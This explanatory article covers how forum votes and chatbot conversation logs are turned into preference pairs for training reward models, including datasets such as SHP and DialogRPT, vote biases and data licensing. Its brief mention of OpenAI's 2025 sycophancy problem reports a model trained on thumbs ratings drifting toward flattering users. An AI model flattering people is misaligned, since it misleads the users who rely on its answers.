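# Implicit feedback for aligning language models: forum votes and conversation logs as preference data

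## What implicit feedback is and which labels it would replace

Implicit feedback is evidence of people's preferences gathered from their ordinary use of a website or program, without asking them for a judgement. Researchers were training search engines on one form of it, clicks, by 2002. For language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers, researchers have mainly studied the votes that forum users give to one another's answers and the messages that people send a chatbot after reading its reply. Developers usually align such models (train them to behave as people want) with judgements from paid workers who compare answers. Votes and conversation logs cost far less, but how many of these paid judgements they can replace is an open question.

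### A forum thread and a conversation

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset is a collection of pairs of Reddit comments that reply to the same post, with their scores. In one example, shown in the copy of the dataset's description on the hosting site DagsHub, a user of the cooking forum AskCulinary asked for the best way to take raspberries apart, "down to the individual seeds". Two of the replies appeared two seconds apart. One suggested Pectinex, an enzyme, and reached a score of 340, while the other reached 166.

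According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, the score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, plus one. A score of 340 could therefore mean 339 upvotes and no downvotes, or 500 upvotes and 161 downvotes. Either way, it is fair evidence that the forum's readers preferred the enzyme answer, and a two-second head start can hardly explain the gap. But the scores don't show how many people saw each comment or why they voted. Few voters may have read both comments, and probably even fewer have tried the enzyme on a raspberry.

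Suppose the same cook asks a chatbot the same question. It recommends crushing the fruit and rinsing the pulp through a sieve, and the cook replies that the little beads have to stay whole because they are a garnish. This message comes from the person who has the problem and, unlike a vote, it includes a reason. But there is no second answer to compare with the first, and it is hard to tell whether the chatbot made a mistake or the cook left something out, since someone who wanted only the seeds might be happy with the sieve.

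Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) illustrate the same difficulty in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* with a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only later said that it should be vegan. They extracted critical feedback from real conversations and used a language model to classify whether each piece applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone, and a human annotator who reviewed 165 of the classifications found 86.1% of them correct. About half of the feedback was therefore unsuitable for training a model that serves everybody, though some of it could help a model adapt to one user.

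A developer can get a comparison from a conversation by treating the answer after a correction as better than the one before it. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the underlying assumption that when a message contains feedback, users are on average more satisfied with the next response than with the previous one. In individual cases the later answer may not be better, because the model may have misunderstood the correction or the user may simply have moved on to the next step.

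### The route that uses explicit labels

These records would replace one part of a longer process. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the standard version, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test.

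The process started with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to produce similar answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. These explicit comparisons gave 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt, each with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much people will prefer it. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, without human labels. The language model being trained, called the policy, wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the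 original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

To get from pairs to numbers, reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a method of 1952 for turning comparisons into scores, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

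The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If a reward model gives two answers rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is σ(2 − 1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person does prefer that answer and 1.31 if they pick the other. The gradient on the reward difference has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a label that contradicts the reward model changes it more than one that agrees. This helps when the model is wrong, but it also makes false labels harmful, because they have the largest effect where the model was confidently right.

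The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, and a pair cannot show whether both answers were excellent or both useless. It also cannot show whether people were indifferent or divided. If half of the readers firmly want the short answer and half firmly want the long one, the best-fitting rewards are equal, as they would be if nobody had a preference. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, object more generally to compressing preferences, which drift over time, into one reward function. That objection applies to paid comparisons as much as to votes.

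During reinforcement learning the policy does not simply maximise the reward model's score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose method InstructGPT follows, subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the supervised model it started from. If β is 0.1 and the policy is ten times as likely as π₀ to write an answer, that answer loses 0.23 points of reward. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of answer. It also keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, because its scores for very different text may be unreliable.

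Explicit labels are also imperfect. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues point out that other people had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to guess what the user wanted.

### Where the line runs between kinds of feedback

An explicit preference label is a judgement someone makes when a developer or researcher asks them to compare or grade answers for training or evaluation. The contractors' rankings are a clear example. When OpenAI asks a ChatGPT user which of two side-by-side answers is better, the user's choice is also an explicit label, even though the user is unpaid.

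A thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer is an in-product rating. Users can give one during normal use, but usually don't. Many researchers class these ratings as explicit feedback, and users are being asked for a judgment. But the people who respond are self-selected, and they usually rate one answer without seeing another, so it makes sense to keep these ratings separate from both of the other kinds of feedback.

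Implicit feedback covers the remaining signals, such as follow-up messages, clicks, and forum votes. Votes are the hardest to classify because a voter clearly means to express approval. They still count as implicit because voters are sorting a page for themselves and other readers, and nobody has asked them to compare two particular comments. A researcher pairs the comments afterwards and compares their scores.

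### Why developers want it

One reason to use implicit feedback is that buying human data is expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Forum votes and conversation logs already exist, although turning them into labels takes some computing.

Explicit ratings are also scarce, because people seldom press the buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation, developers gave thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns. A language model that judged the tone of the developers' own messages found a positive or negative signal in about 8%, most of it negative. Its labels matched those of human raters in 75% of the cases checked. This signal is more common but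 rougher, and it measures satisfaction rather than correctness, since a developer may be content with code that has a subtle bug. Prompting people to rate more often can disrupt them, which is why Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, turned to logs.

Labels also differ in whose tasks and tastes they reflect. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, argue that annotators judge in artificial conditions and that their output grows with the labelling budget, while conversations grow with use and come from people with real aims. They measured variety as the average distance between requests in samples from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from two annotated datasets. WildChat scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for the older annotated set, HH-RLHF, and 0.848 for the newer one, HelpSteer2. Carefully built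 annotation can evidently come close to real conversations in variety, but it cannot so easily draw on people who needed the answers.

### The precedent of clicks

Web search faced much the same choice two decades earlier. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims observed that users rarely give explicit feedback, but search engines' log files hold plenty of information at almost no cost. However, a click does not show that a page is relevant in any absolute sense, because users look at only the first few results and may miss a much better page far below. Joachims therefore read clicks as comparisons. If someone clicks links 1, 3 and 7, they have presumably seen link 2 and passed over it, so link 3 should rank above link 2. Likewise, link 7 should rank above links 2, 4, 5 and 6. A ranking function that learned from such pairs outperformed Google for a particular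 group of users after a couple of hundred training examples.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, later checked the method against explicit judgements. Preferences inferred from clicks agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 89.5% agreement among the judges themselves. When the researchers secretly swapped Google's top two results, users still favoured whichever came first. When the judges rated the second link as more relevant, ten clicks went to the first link alone and seven to the second alone. Reading clicks as comparisons removes part of this bias, since it produces a pair only when the user skips a higher link.

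In work on language models, Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model directly to research on learning to rank, including ranking from clicks. Radlinski and Joachims extracted preferences from chains of search queries in which people reworded the same question, much as chatbot users now rephrase a request.

A search page shows ten links at once, but a chatbot normally shows one answer, so there is no skipped option to compare it with. Users also rarely click on anything in chat, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They instead recorded paid participants' mouse movements and gaze, and predicted which of two answers a participant preferred with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for a reward model that used only the text. Unlike a normal chat, though, their experiment showed both answers on the screen. A forum page also shows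 several answers, but a vote doesn't record which others the voter read.

### Four jobs for the same signal

The claim that votes or logs can replace labels has four possible meanings, and a signal good enough for one use may fail in another.

The most literal replacement is in reward-model training. The pipeline stays the same, but the preference pairs come from votes or conversations instead of annotators' comparisons. This requires good data, because reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

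A more modest plan is to pre-train the reward model on implicit feedback and finish with explicit labels. The model then needs to learn only roughly what a good answer looks like from the votes, and the later labels can correct some of its mistakes. If this works, developers would still have to buy explicit labels, but fewer of them.

Developers can also train the policy directly. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's follow-up message, then used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original. They trained the policy to prefer the remaining rewrites with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a reward model during training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also describes training on conversations instead of curated labels, using a method whose training signal falls close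 to zero when the follow-up is unrelated to the answer.

The remaining job is evaluation, which means finding out which model people like better or where a model fails. Nam and colleagues propose their tone measure mainly for this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests in which a small number of users try a new model before its launch while the company tracks thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Random noise matters less here than in training on single examples because it averages out over many users, but a bias that most users share remains. In April 2025 OpenAI also added thumbs data as a reward signal in training an update to GPT-4o. When the same ratings are used both to train a model and to judge it, the evaluation cannot reveal their bias.

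## How forum votes become preference pairs

A forum thread contains a question, several answers and a score for each answer. To turn these into preference pairs, researchers have to decide which differences in score reflect a real preference. Different groups use different rules for this, so they can get different pairs from the same thread.

### ELI5 and its reference answers

Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5) is a subreddit, or section of Reddit, where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) turned the forum into a dataset to train models for long-form question answering, not to collect preferences. Long-form answers run to a paragraph or more and respond to open questions, such as how jellyfish function without brains, while most earlier datasets had answers of a word or a short phrase. The forum suited this purpose because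 its users try to write self-contained answers in simple language.

The researchers took threads up to July 2018 and kept questions that scored at least two and had at least one answer that did too. Scores start at one, so a score of two means that at least one other reader approved. About 272,000 questions passed. For each question, the highest-scoring answer became the reference, which the model is trained to write and which its output is compared with in tests. To give the model source material, the researchers retrieved 100 pages per question from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept only the most relevant passages, about 860 words per question on average.

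The votes picked out acceptable answers fairly well. Fan and colleagues read 500 of the reference answers and found that 94.5% fully addressed the question. But this doesn't show that the runners-up were worse. In 63% of the threads, at least one other answer also reached a score of two, and the researchers counted these answers as valid and said they could be added to the training data. A preference dataset would have to mark many of them as rejected.

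Questions on a popular forum also recur. Fan and colleagues tried to keep near-duplicates out of their test data by choosing test questions that shared few distinctive words with any other question. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found that this had not worked in the version of ELI5 used in KILT, a benchmark for tasks that need outside knowledge. They took 300 validation questions (held-out questions for checking a model during development), retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each, and asked three crowdworkers whether each pair asked roughly the same thing. The training data contained at least one paraphrase for 81% of the validation questions.

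That figure is rough because agreement among the crowdworkers was only fair. An automatic classifier found paraphrases for 43.6% of the whole validation set, but the researchers saw it miss many real ones. Either figure is high enough that a model that does well on the held-out questions may have memorized answers to the same questions worded differently. A reward model trained and tested on one forum could benefit in the same way.

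### Why a score is not yet a preference

Suppose one ELI5 answer has a score of 60 and another has 40. If 1,000 people saw the first answer and 400 saw the second, readers of the second were actually more likely to approve of it. A simple model separates the two quantities:

s = e × a

Here s is the net score, e is the exposure (the number of people who saw the answer and could have voted), and a is the average net approval per reader. In the example, a is 0.06 for the answer with 60 points and 0.10 for the answer with 40. Reddit shows s but not e, so the two scores alone are not enough to tell which answer has the higher a.

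Posting times help because early answers usually have more exposure. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that early replies in a large sample of Reddit threads tended to attract more votes and replies. If the earlier of two answers has the higher score, its readers may have liked it more, or more people may have seen it. But if the later answer has the higher score and no more people saw it, its approval per reader must also be higher. Stanford's description of its Human Preferences dataset makes this argument against using ELI5 as preference data, since ELI5 provides comments and scores without posting times.

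The argument depends on the earlier answer having had at least as much exposure as the later one, which is usually but not always true. It also leaves out herding, in which visible votes influence later ones.

### Pairs from scores alone

In 2021 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, built millions of pairs without using posting times. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted them for pre-training reward models. Their largest source was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, the site for programmers. Users there vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The researchers gave each answer a score:

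score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative number of upvotes got −1, so "upvotes" here must mean upvotes minus downvotes.

An answer's score is log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the answer was accepted. An accepted answer with 30 upvotes scores 6, because log₂ 31 is about 4.95. Unaccepted answers with 5 and 7 upvotes both score 3, since log₂ 6 is about 2.58 and log₂ 8 is 3, so they cannot form a pair. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different scores, skipping questions without such a pair. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

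The logarithm makes ratios matter more than differences. An answer that wasn't accepted scores 3 with 5 to 10 upvotes, 4 with 11 to 21, and 5 with 22 to 44. Many small gaps in votes therefore disappear, which is sensible when a couple of votes could be chance. But rounding also creates arbitrary cutoffs, so answers with 4 and 5 upvotes can form a pair even though answers with 5 and 10 cannot.

Accepting an answer raises its score about as much as doubling its upvotes. An accepted answer with 5 upvotes scores 4 and beats an unaccepted one with 10. This weight is defensible because the asker has the problem and may have tried the solution, whereas a voter may only have read it. In this respect, acceptance is more like a chatbot user's follow-up message than a vote. But it is still only one person's opinion, and the asker may have accepted the first answer that worked.

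For Reddit, Askell and colleagues used a simpler rule. From each post they sampled two chains of comments that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They describe no minimum gap in upvotes and no condition on when the comments were posted, so a comment with 41 upvotes could be labelled better than one with 40 posted hours later. They removed deleted comments and comments by bots, and used about 50 subreddits that they believed had the best data. These included ELI5 and AskHistorians, but also Showerthoughts and gaming, where voters may well reward a joke over an explanation. This produced 1.1 million training pairs.

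The researchers then converted each pair in which A beat B into two comparisons. In one, A with the label "good" beats A with the label "bad", and in the other, B with the label "bad" beats B with the label "good". Reward models pre-trained this way adapted better to other preference data. But the conversion loses some of the information in the votes, because a thread's second-best answer, which may be excellent, now counts as bad.

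### Pairs of similar age

Gao and colleagues at Microsoft had dealt with timing a year earlier, in work on a family of ranking models called DialogRPT. They wanted chatbots to give more engaging replies, and used Reddit to learn which replies people respond to. They measured the response by net score, number of direct replies, and length of the longest conversation that followed. The net score correlated only weakly with the other two, at about 0.35 and 0.33. People evidently upvote many comments they don't answer, and a comment can start a long argument without getting a high score.

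To make a pair, the researchers took two replies to the same comment or post, written no more than an hour apart. The gap in votes between the replies had to exceed a threshold, set both in absolute terms and by rank within the thread. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could be the rejected reply but never the chosen one. This rule keeps the model from learning to prefer the less unpopular of two replies that readers disliked.

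The full training set contains 133 million pairs from Reddit data from 2011 and 2012. About 41 million compare replies by net score. The rest compare replies by how much conversation followed, or pair real replies with random or machine-written ones.

The one-hour window limits the head start a reply can have but doesn't remove it. An hour matters little in a thread that people read for a week, but in a fast thread it might cover most of the voting, and the earlier reply can still get more votes because it was posted first.

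### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) has stricter time criteria. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built it from Reddit posts written before 2023, for training reward models and evaluating generated text. It contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits. ELI5 supplies 21,676 pairs, or just under 6%.

The researchers first chose subreddits that had at least 100,000 subscribers, where most posts were questions or instructions and users valued helpful replies. The replies also had to be based on something more objective than personal experience, so the researchers included askscience and excluded AskAmericans.

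Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the researchers started with those and searched for the 25 posts most similar to each. The search gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit, but it probably also gathered many versions of the same question. They later put 90% of the posts in the training set and split the rest between validation and testing. Different wordings of the same question can therefore end up in different sets, even though no single post appears in more than one. Krishna and colleagues found the same problem in ELI5.

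The researchers then filtered the posts and comments. A post had to consist of text, not just a link, and have a score of at least 10. They excluded edited posts, adult content, and posts by moderators or deleted users. They considered only comments that replied directly to the post and had a score of at least 2, and dropped those by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked. Because of this minimum score, SHP pairs an answer that somebody liked with one that people liked more. A reward model trained on SHP gets few examples of answers that voters rejected outright, and the researchers warn against using the dataset to teach a model what is harmful.

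The last step was to pair the comments by time. Two comments form a pair only if the higher-scoring one, which becomes the chosen comment, appeared no earlier than the other. A numbered list on the dataset's page reverses this order, but the page's introduction gives it correctly. So does the page's definition of the field `seconds_difference`, which is the number of seconds from the rejected comment to the chosen one and is never negative. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which still uses SHP, gives the same order.

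Suppose a post has three comments, written at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, with scores of 40, 60 and 15. They make three possible pairs, but only the 9:00 and 10:00 pair passes, because its later comment has the higher score. The 11:00 comment scored lowest, but it may be worse or may have come too late for most readers to see. The table compares this method with other ways of treating Reddit scores.

| Comments compared | Higher score wins | DialogRPT: at most one hour apart | SHP: later comment must win |
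|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (9:00) and 60 (10:00) | 60 chosen | 60 chosen, if the gap is large enough | 60 chosen |
| 40 (9:00) and 15 (11:00) | 40 chosen | no pair | no pair |
| 60 (10:00) and 15 (11:00) | 60 chosen | 60 chosen, if the gap is large enough | no pair |

SHP's rule discards many pairs in which the earlier answer was better, but the labels on the rest are more trustworthy. This seems a good trade, since Reddit threads are plentiful. But the rule also means that the chosen comment is never earlier than the rejected one, and people who comment late can read what others have written. Krishna and colleagues point out that Reddit users don't write their answers independently and may try to add a different perspective. A late comment could earn its votes by adding one missing detail to the thread, and a reward model given only the question and two comments would learn to treat it as the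 better answer.

A few busy threads could also dominate the data. A post with 50 comments has 1,225 possible pairs, so the researchers collected at most 50 comments per post. Even so, one comment may appear in many pairs, and a model can easily memorise it. The researchers suggest taking only a few pairs from each post and keeping those in which the chosen comment scored at least twice as high as the other. In their test on AskCulinary, training on a smaller set filtered this way improved accuracy on most of the test data.

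The ratio is a crude measure of how strongly people preferred an answer. In the raspberry example, the scores of 340 and 166 have a ratio of just over 2. Scores of 4 and 2 have nearly the same ratio, but a difference of two votes could easily be chance. DialogRPT handles such cases better by combining an absolute threshold with a relative one.

The engineering, cooking and baking subreddits together supply about 42% of SHP, while AskHistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources, supplies less than 1%. On most of the other subreddits few comments cite sources, and the researchers caution that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

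The same group later extended the collection to Stack Exchange and many more subreddits. The result, *SHP-2*, contains 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas, with the same rule about time. For Stack Exchange, the researchers lowered the minimum post score from 10 to 5 and included answers with negative scores. They reasoned that stricter moderation there removes abuse, so a negative score probably means that an answer is wrong. The Stack Exchange pairs therefore include some of the bad answers that SHP lacks.

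### Access and licences

Most of these researchers got their data free, on terms that have since changed. Stanford's team scraped Reddit under its early 2023 rules, without contacting the company. Under those rules, users owned their posts, and Reddit granted a revocable licence to copy and display them. Later that year, The Decoder reported, Reddit announced that it would charge companies for its programming interface, which software uses to retrieve posts. The new terms barred anyone using the interface from training AI models on users' posts without the rightsholders' permission.

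Reddit licenses its data. In May 2024 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that the company was "not against using Reddit data to train AIs" but wanted clear terms, and described Google as a good partner. According to Data Phoenix's summary of the policy Reddit published at the time, commercial users need a contract, while researchers have separate ways to get access. People who post on Reddit have already agreed to let the company train AI models on their content, under the user agreement that Dr_Jeff (2026) quotes in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*.

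Courts have not yet decided what happens to a developer who takes the posts without a contract. Reddit has sued Anthropic, alleging that it used bots to copy posts for training Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that a federal judge returned the case to a California state court in March 2026 because Reddit's claims concern matters such as breach of contract, not copyright. Fair use, the defence AI companies have relied on in lawsuits over books, applies only to copyright claims. Reddit separately accuses the data scraper SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity of wrongly obtaining its posts from Google's search results. A judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss that case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

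Stack Exchange was much more open from the start. Its users publish under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone share and adapt their work. In *Attribution Required* (2009), Stack Overflow reminded people who reused posts that they had to credit the source, and mentioned that it provided all its data as a download. Askell and colleagues used a copy of this download from the Internet Archive.

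Stack Exchange released its data there for the last time in April 2024, according to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. Since July 2024, people have had to log in to download it. They must agree that the file is for their own use and for projects that do not include training a large language model, according to the terms reproduced in Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*. If they pass it on for such training, the company may refuse them future downloads.

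Volunteers still repost Stack Exchange's data files under the Creative Commons licence. Their *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)* (Stack Exchange Community, 2026) warns that the company's June 2025 release contained fake entries added as watermarks. Anyone making preference pairs from that release would first have to find and remove them.

Companies that want to train on Stack Overflow's data are supposed to pay for it. *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes access as a subscription, under which a partner that loses access must retrain its models without the data. Stack Overflow also says there that academic institutions should not face restrictions on legitimate research. It advertises to commercial customers more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators". The votes are now part of what the company sells, so a commercial developer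 who hopes to save money on paid comparisons has to include the licence fee in the calculation.

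## What upvotes measure besides answer quality

A forum answer's score depends partly on how good its readers thought it was, but also on how many people saw it, what score it already had when they saw it, and which of them voted. A reward model trained on the scores learns from all of these influences. Researchers can remove some of them using data that forums publish, but removing others would require records that forums keep private or never collected.

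### Exposure

Suppose 1,000 people read answer A and 5% upvote it, while 200 people read answer B and 10% upvote it. A gets 50 votes and B gets 20, so a label based only on the scores would wrongly mark A as preferred, even though B's readers were twice as likely to upvote it.

If the exposure is known, we can correct for it by dividing each vote by the chance that a visitor saw the answer. Suppose the thread had 1,000 visitors, all of whom saw A and 200 of whom saw B. A's 50 votes then count once each, while B's 20 votes count five times each, for a total of 100. This estimates how many votes B would have received if every visitor had read it, assuming the 200 who did were typical. B now leads 100 to 50, in line with the approval rates.

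Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, worked out this correction for search engines. Their estimator judges a new ranking system by where it would place the results that people clicked:

R̂(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y rank(y | S) / p(y), summing over the results y clicked in search i

Here n is the number of searches, S is the new system, and rank(y | S) is the position S would give to result y, with 1 at the top. The term p(y) is the probability that the user looked at the position where y originally appeared. A lower total is better because S then puts useful results near the top.

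In the simplest version of the model, users click every relevant result they see and nothing else. A relevant result then gets a click with probability p(y), the probability that the user sees it. Each click contributes rank/p(y), so the result's average contribution is p(y) × rank/p(y) = rank. The estimate is therefore, on average, what it would be if every user had looked at every result.

This weighting works only if every relevant result had some chance of being seen, since no weight can recover a vote that nobody could have cast. The exposure must also depend only on things the researcher can observe. Random clicks on irrelevant results do less harm, because with enough data the method still finds the best ranking as long as users are more likely to click a relevant result they see than an irrelevant one. The main practical problem is that very low exposure produces very large weights.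 If 1% of visitors saw an answer, a single upvote counts as 100. Joachims and colleagues therefore set a minimum value for p, which reintroduces a little bias but makes the estimates more stable.

They also ran simulations in which they knew which results were relevant. A ranking model that ignored exposure hardly improved as they gave it more clicks, while the weighted version approached the performance of a model trained on complete manual ratings. Having millions of votes in a forum dataset likewise doesn't reduce a bias that all the votes share.

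To estimate how likely users were to look at each position on a live search engine for scientific articles, the researchers spent a week swapping the top result with a random one from the first 21. They then compared how often people clicked the same result in each place. Users were only about 12% as likely to look at the lowest positions as at the top one. A ranking function trained on three weeks of weighted clicks beat the engine's hand-tuned one.

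Only the operator of a site can run an experiment like this, and outsiders lack even a count of how many people saw each answer. Stack Exchange publishes the number of views for each question. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) uses that number, but none of its 41 variables counts views of individual answers. Question views are an imperfect substitute, because a visitor may read only the top answer and the total includes visits from before later answers were posted. However, Stack Exchange's data shows when votes arrived, so researchers can reconstruct the order of the answers over time and guess at each answer's exposure.

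Reddit's programming interface gives a post's net score but not the real number of upvotes, according to Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) in *GuessTheKarma*. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, report that Reddit used to distort posts' upvote and downvote totals to hinder spammers, and removed the totals from the site in 2014. They also report that Reddit shows only the top 200 comments of a thread by default, although popular threads attract thousands. Most comments in such a thread have almost no chance of being seen, so weighting could not correct for their lack of exposure even if Reddit released its logs.

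The effect of exposure can be large. Dev and colleagues cite a study by Gilbert, who found that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The links were the same each time, so something other than their content, such as the time of day, must have made the difference.

### What the timestamp rule can and cannot do

Instead of using view counts, SHP, the Stanford dataset of Reddit comments, includes a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score. Its labels are reliable only if the later comment had no more readers than the earlier one.

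In the earlier example, if answer A came before answer B, the rule produces no pair. This avoids the false label but also loses the true one, which weighting would have recovered. If B came first and A still reached 1,000 readers, the rule wrongly marks A as chosen. This could happen in a thread that is quiet for an hour and then reaches Reddit's front page. It could also happen because Reddit sorts comments by their votes, so a late comment that gets a few quick upvotes may sit above an early one for most of the thread's life. Nobody can tell how often this happens from the public data, which lacks view counts.

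The rule is also wasteful. It probably discards most of the possible pairs, because earlier comments tend to score higher, though Stanford gives no figure. The pairs it keeps are unusual, since a later comment with half as many readers as the earlier one needs more than twice the approval rate to overtake it. The reward model therefore gets fewer examples of close decisions, which are the hardest to predict.

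A more awkward problem is that the chosen comment in SHP is never the earlier one. Joachims and colleagues describe a similar problem in search. If a click counts as a preference over the results that the user skipped, every preference contradicts the displayed order, and ranking models trained on these preferences tend to reverse that order. A reward model trained on SHP doesn't see the posting times, but it can learn to prefer whatever late comments have in common, such as a phrase like "as others have said".

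A developer could test for this by training a classifier to guess which of two comments came later from their text alone. If the classifier does much better than chance on comments with similar scores, a reward model could be using the same clues. Adding pairs from a rule like DialogRPT's, which accepts either comment as the winner if the two appeared within an hour of each other, would weaken the pattern but also reintroduce some exposure bias.

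### Herding

Readers can usually see the votes already cast, so a high score may attract more upvotes regardless of the answer's quality, even when two answers have the same number of readers. This effect is hard to show by observing a forum, because good answers also collect votes early and keep collecting them.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, avoided the problem with a randomized experiment on an unnamed social news site. It covered 101,281 comments posted between December 2010 and May 2011. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an automatic upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received a downvote, and the other 95,290 were left alone as controls. Comments were randomly assigned to these groups, so differences in quality could not explain the results.

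The next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than a control comment. The final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on ratings, because other users' corrective upvotes cancelled out the further downvotes they attracted.

Seeing the manipulated score changed at least some users' opinions. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor's (2013) own summary of the work, reports that the same groups of users cast a larger share of upvotes when they saw it. The researchers found little evidence that the extra upvotes came from a visible upvote drawing in more generous voters.

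A 25% lift can reverse a close pair. If one comment would have scored 40 and another 48, one lucky early upvote could bring the first to 50. The same lift would not close a twofold gap, which supports Stanford's advice to use pairs with a score ratio of at least 2. But 25% is the average effect of one artificial vote, and a real comment may get several early votes by luck. According to MIT News, the researchers found positive herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but none in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Votes on technical answers may therefore be less distorted than votes on opinions, though this comes from one experiment on one site.

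Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Every two minutes, their program picked a new post and a new comment and randomly assigned each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It cast the vote after a delay of up to an hour and recorded the score four days later. The researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups.

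| Experiment | After one artificial upvote | After one artificial downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | final rating up 25% | no significant lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | final score up 11% | final score down 5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | no significant change in the average | final score down 37% |

Comments, which preference datasets use, show the reverse of the earlier pattern. A downvote lowered scores substantially, while an upvote didn't significantly raise the average score, although tests on the whole distribution did find a difference. The most likely explanation is visibility. The first site listed comments in order of time, so an early vote could change people's opinion of a comment but not its place on the page. On Reddit a vote can change both, and Glenski and Weninger suggest that one downvote may push a comment in a large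 thread out of the 200 that readers see.

The averages are also unreliable, since most of the comments never received a vote and a few had very high scores. Still, the result suggests that an unlucky start can keep a good comment's score low on Reddit. SHP then either excludes the comment because its score is below 2 or includes it as the rejected response in a pair.

Stanford acknowledges that its labels may differ from what people would choose without seeing the score. Reddit's public data contains each comment's final score but not the order of the votes, so nobody can use it to undo the herding. Researchers can only avoid pairs with close scores, where herding matters most. The sites could do more, for example by hiding the score until a reader has voted, as Dev and colleagues propose.

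### Early votes, position and reputation on Stack Exchange

Dev and colleagues used a September 2017 copy of Stack Exchange data to study how much an answer's early votes and its position on the page affect its later votes. They examined three sites, on English, mathematics and general computing. A simple regression of later votes on early ones gives a biased estimate of the early votes' effect, because good answers do well in both periods.

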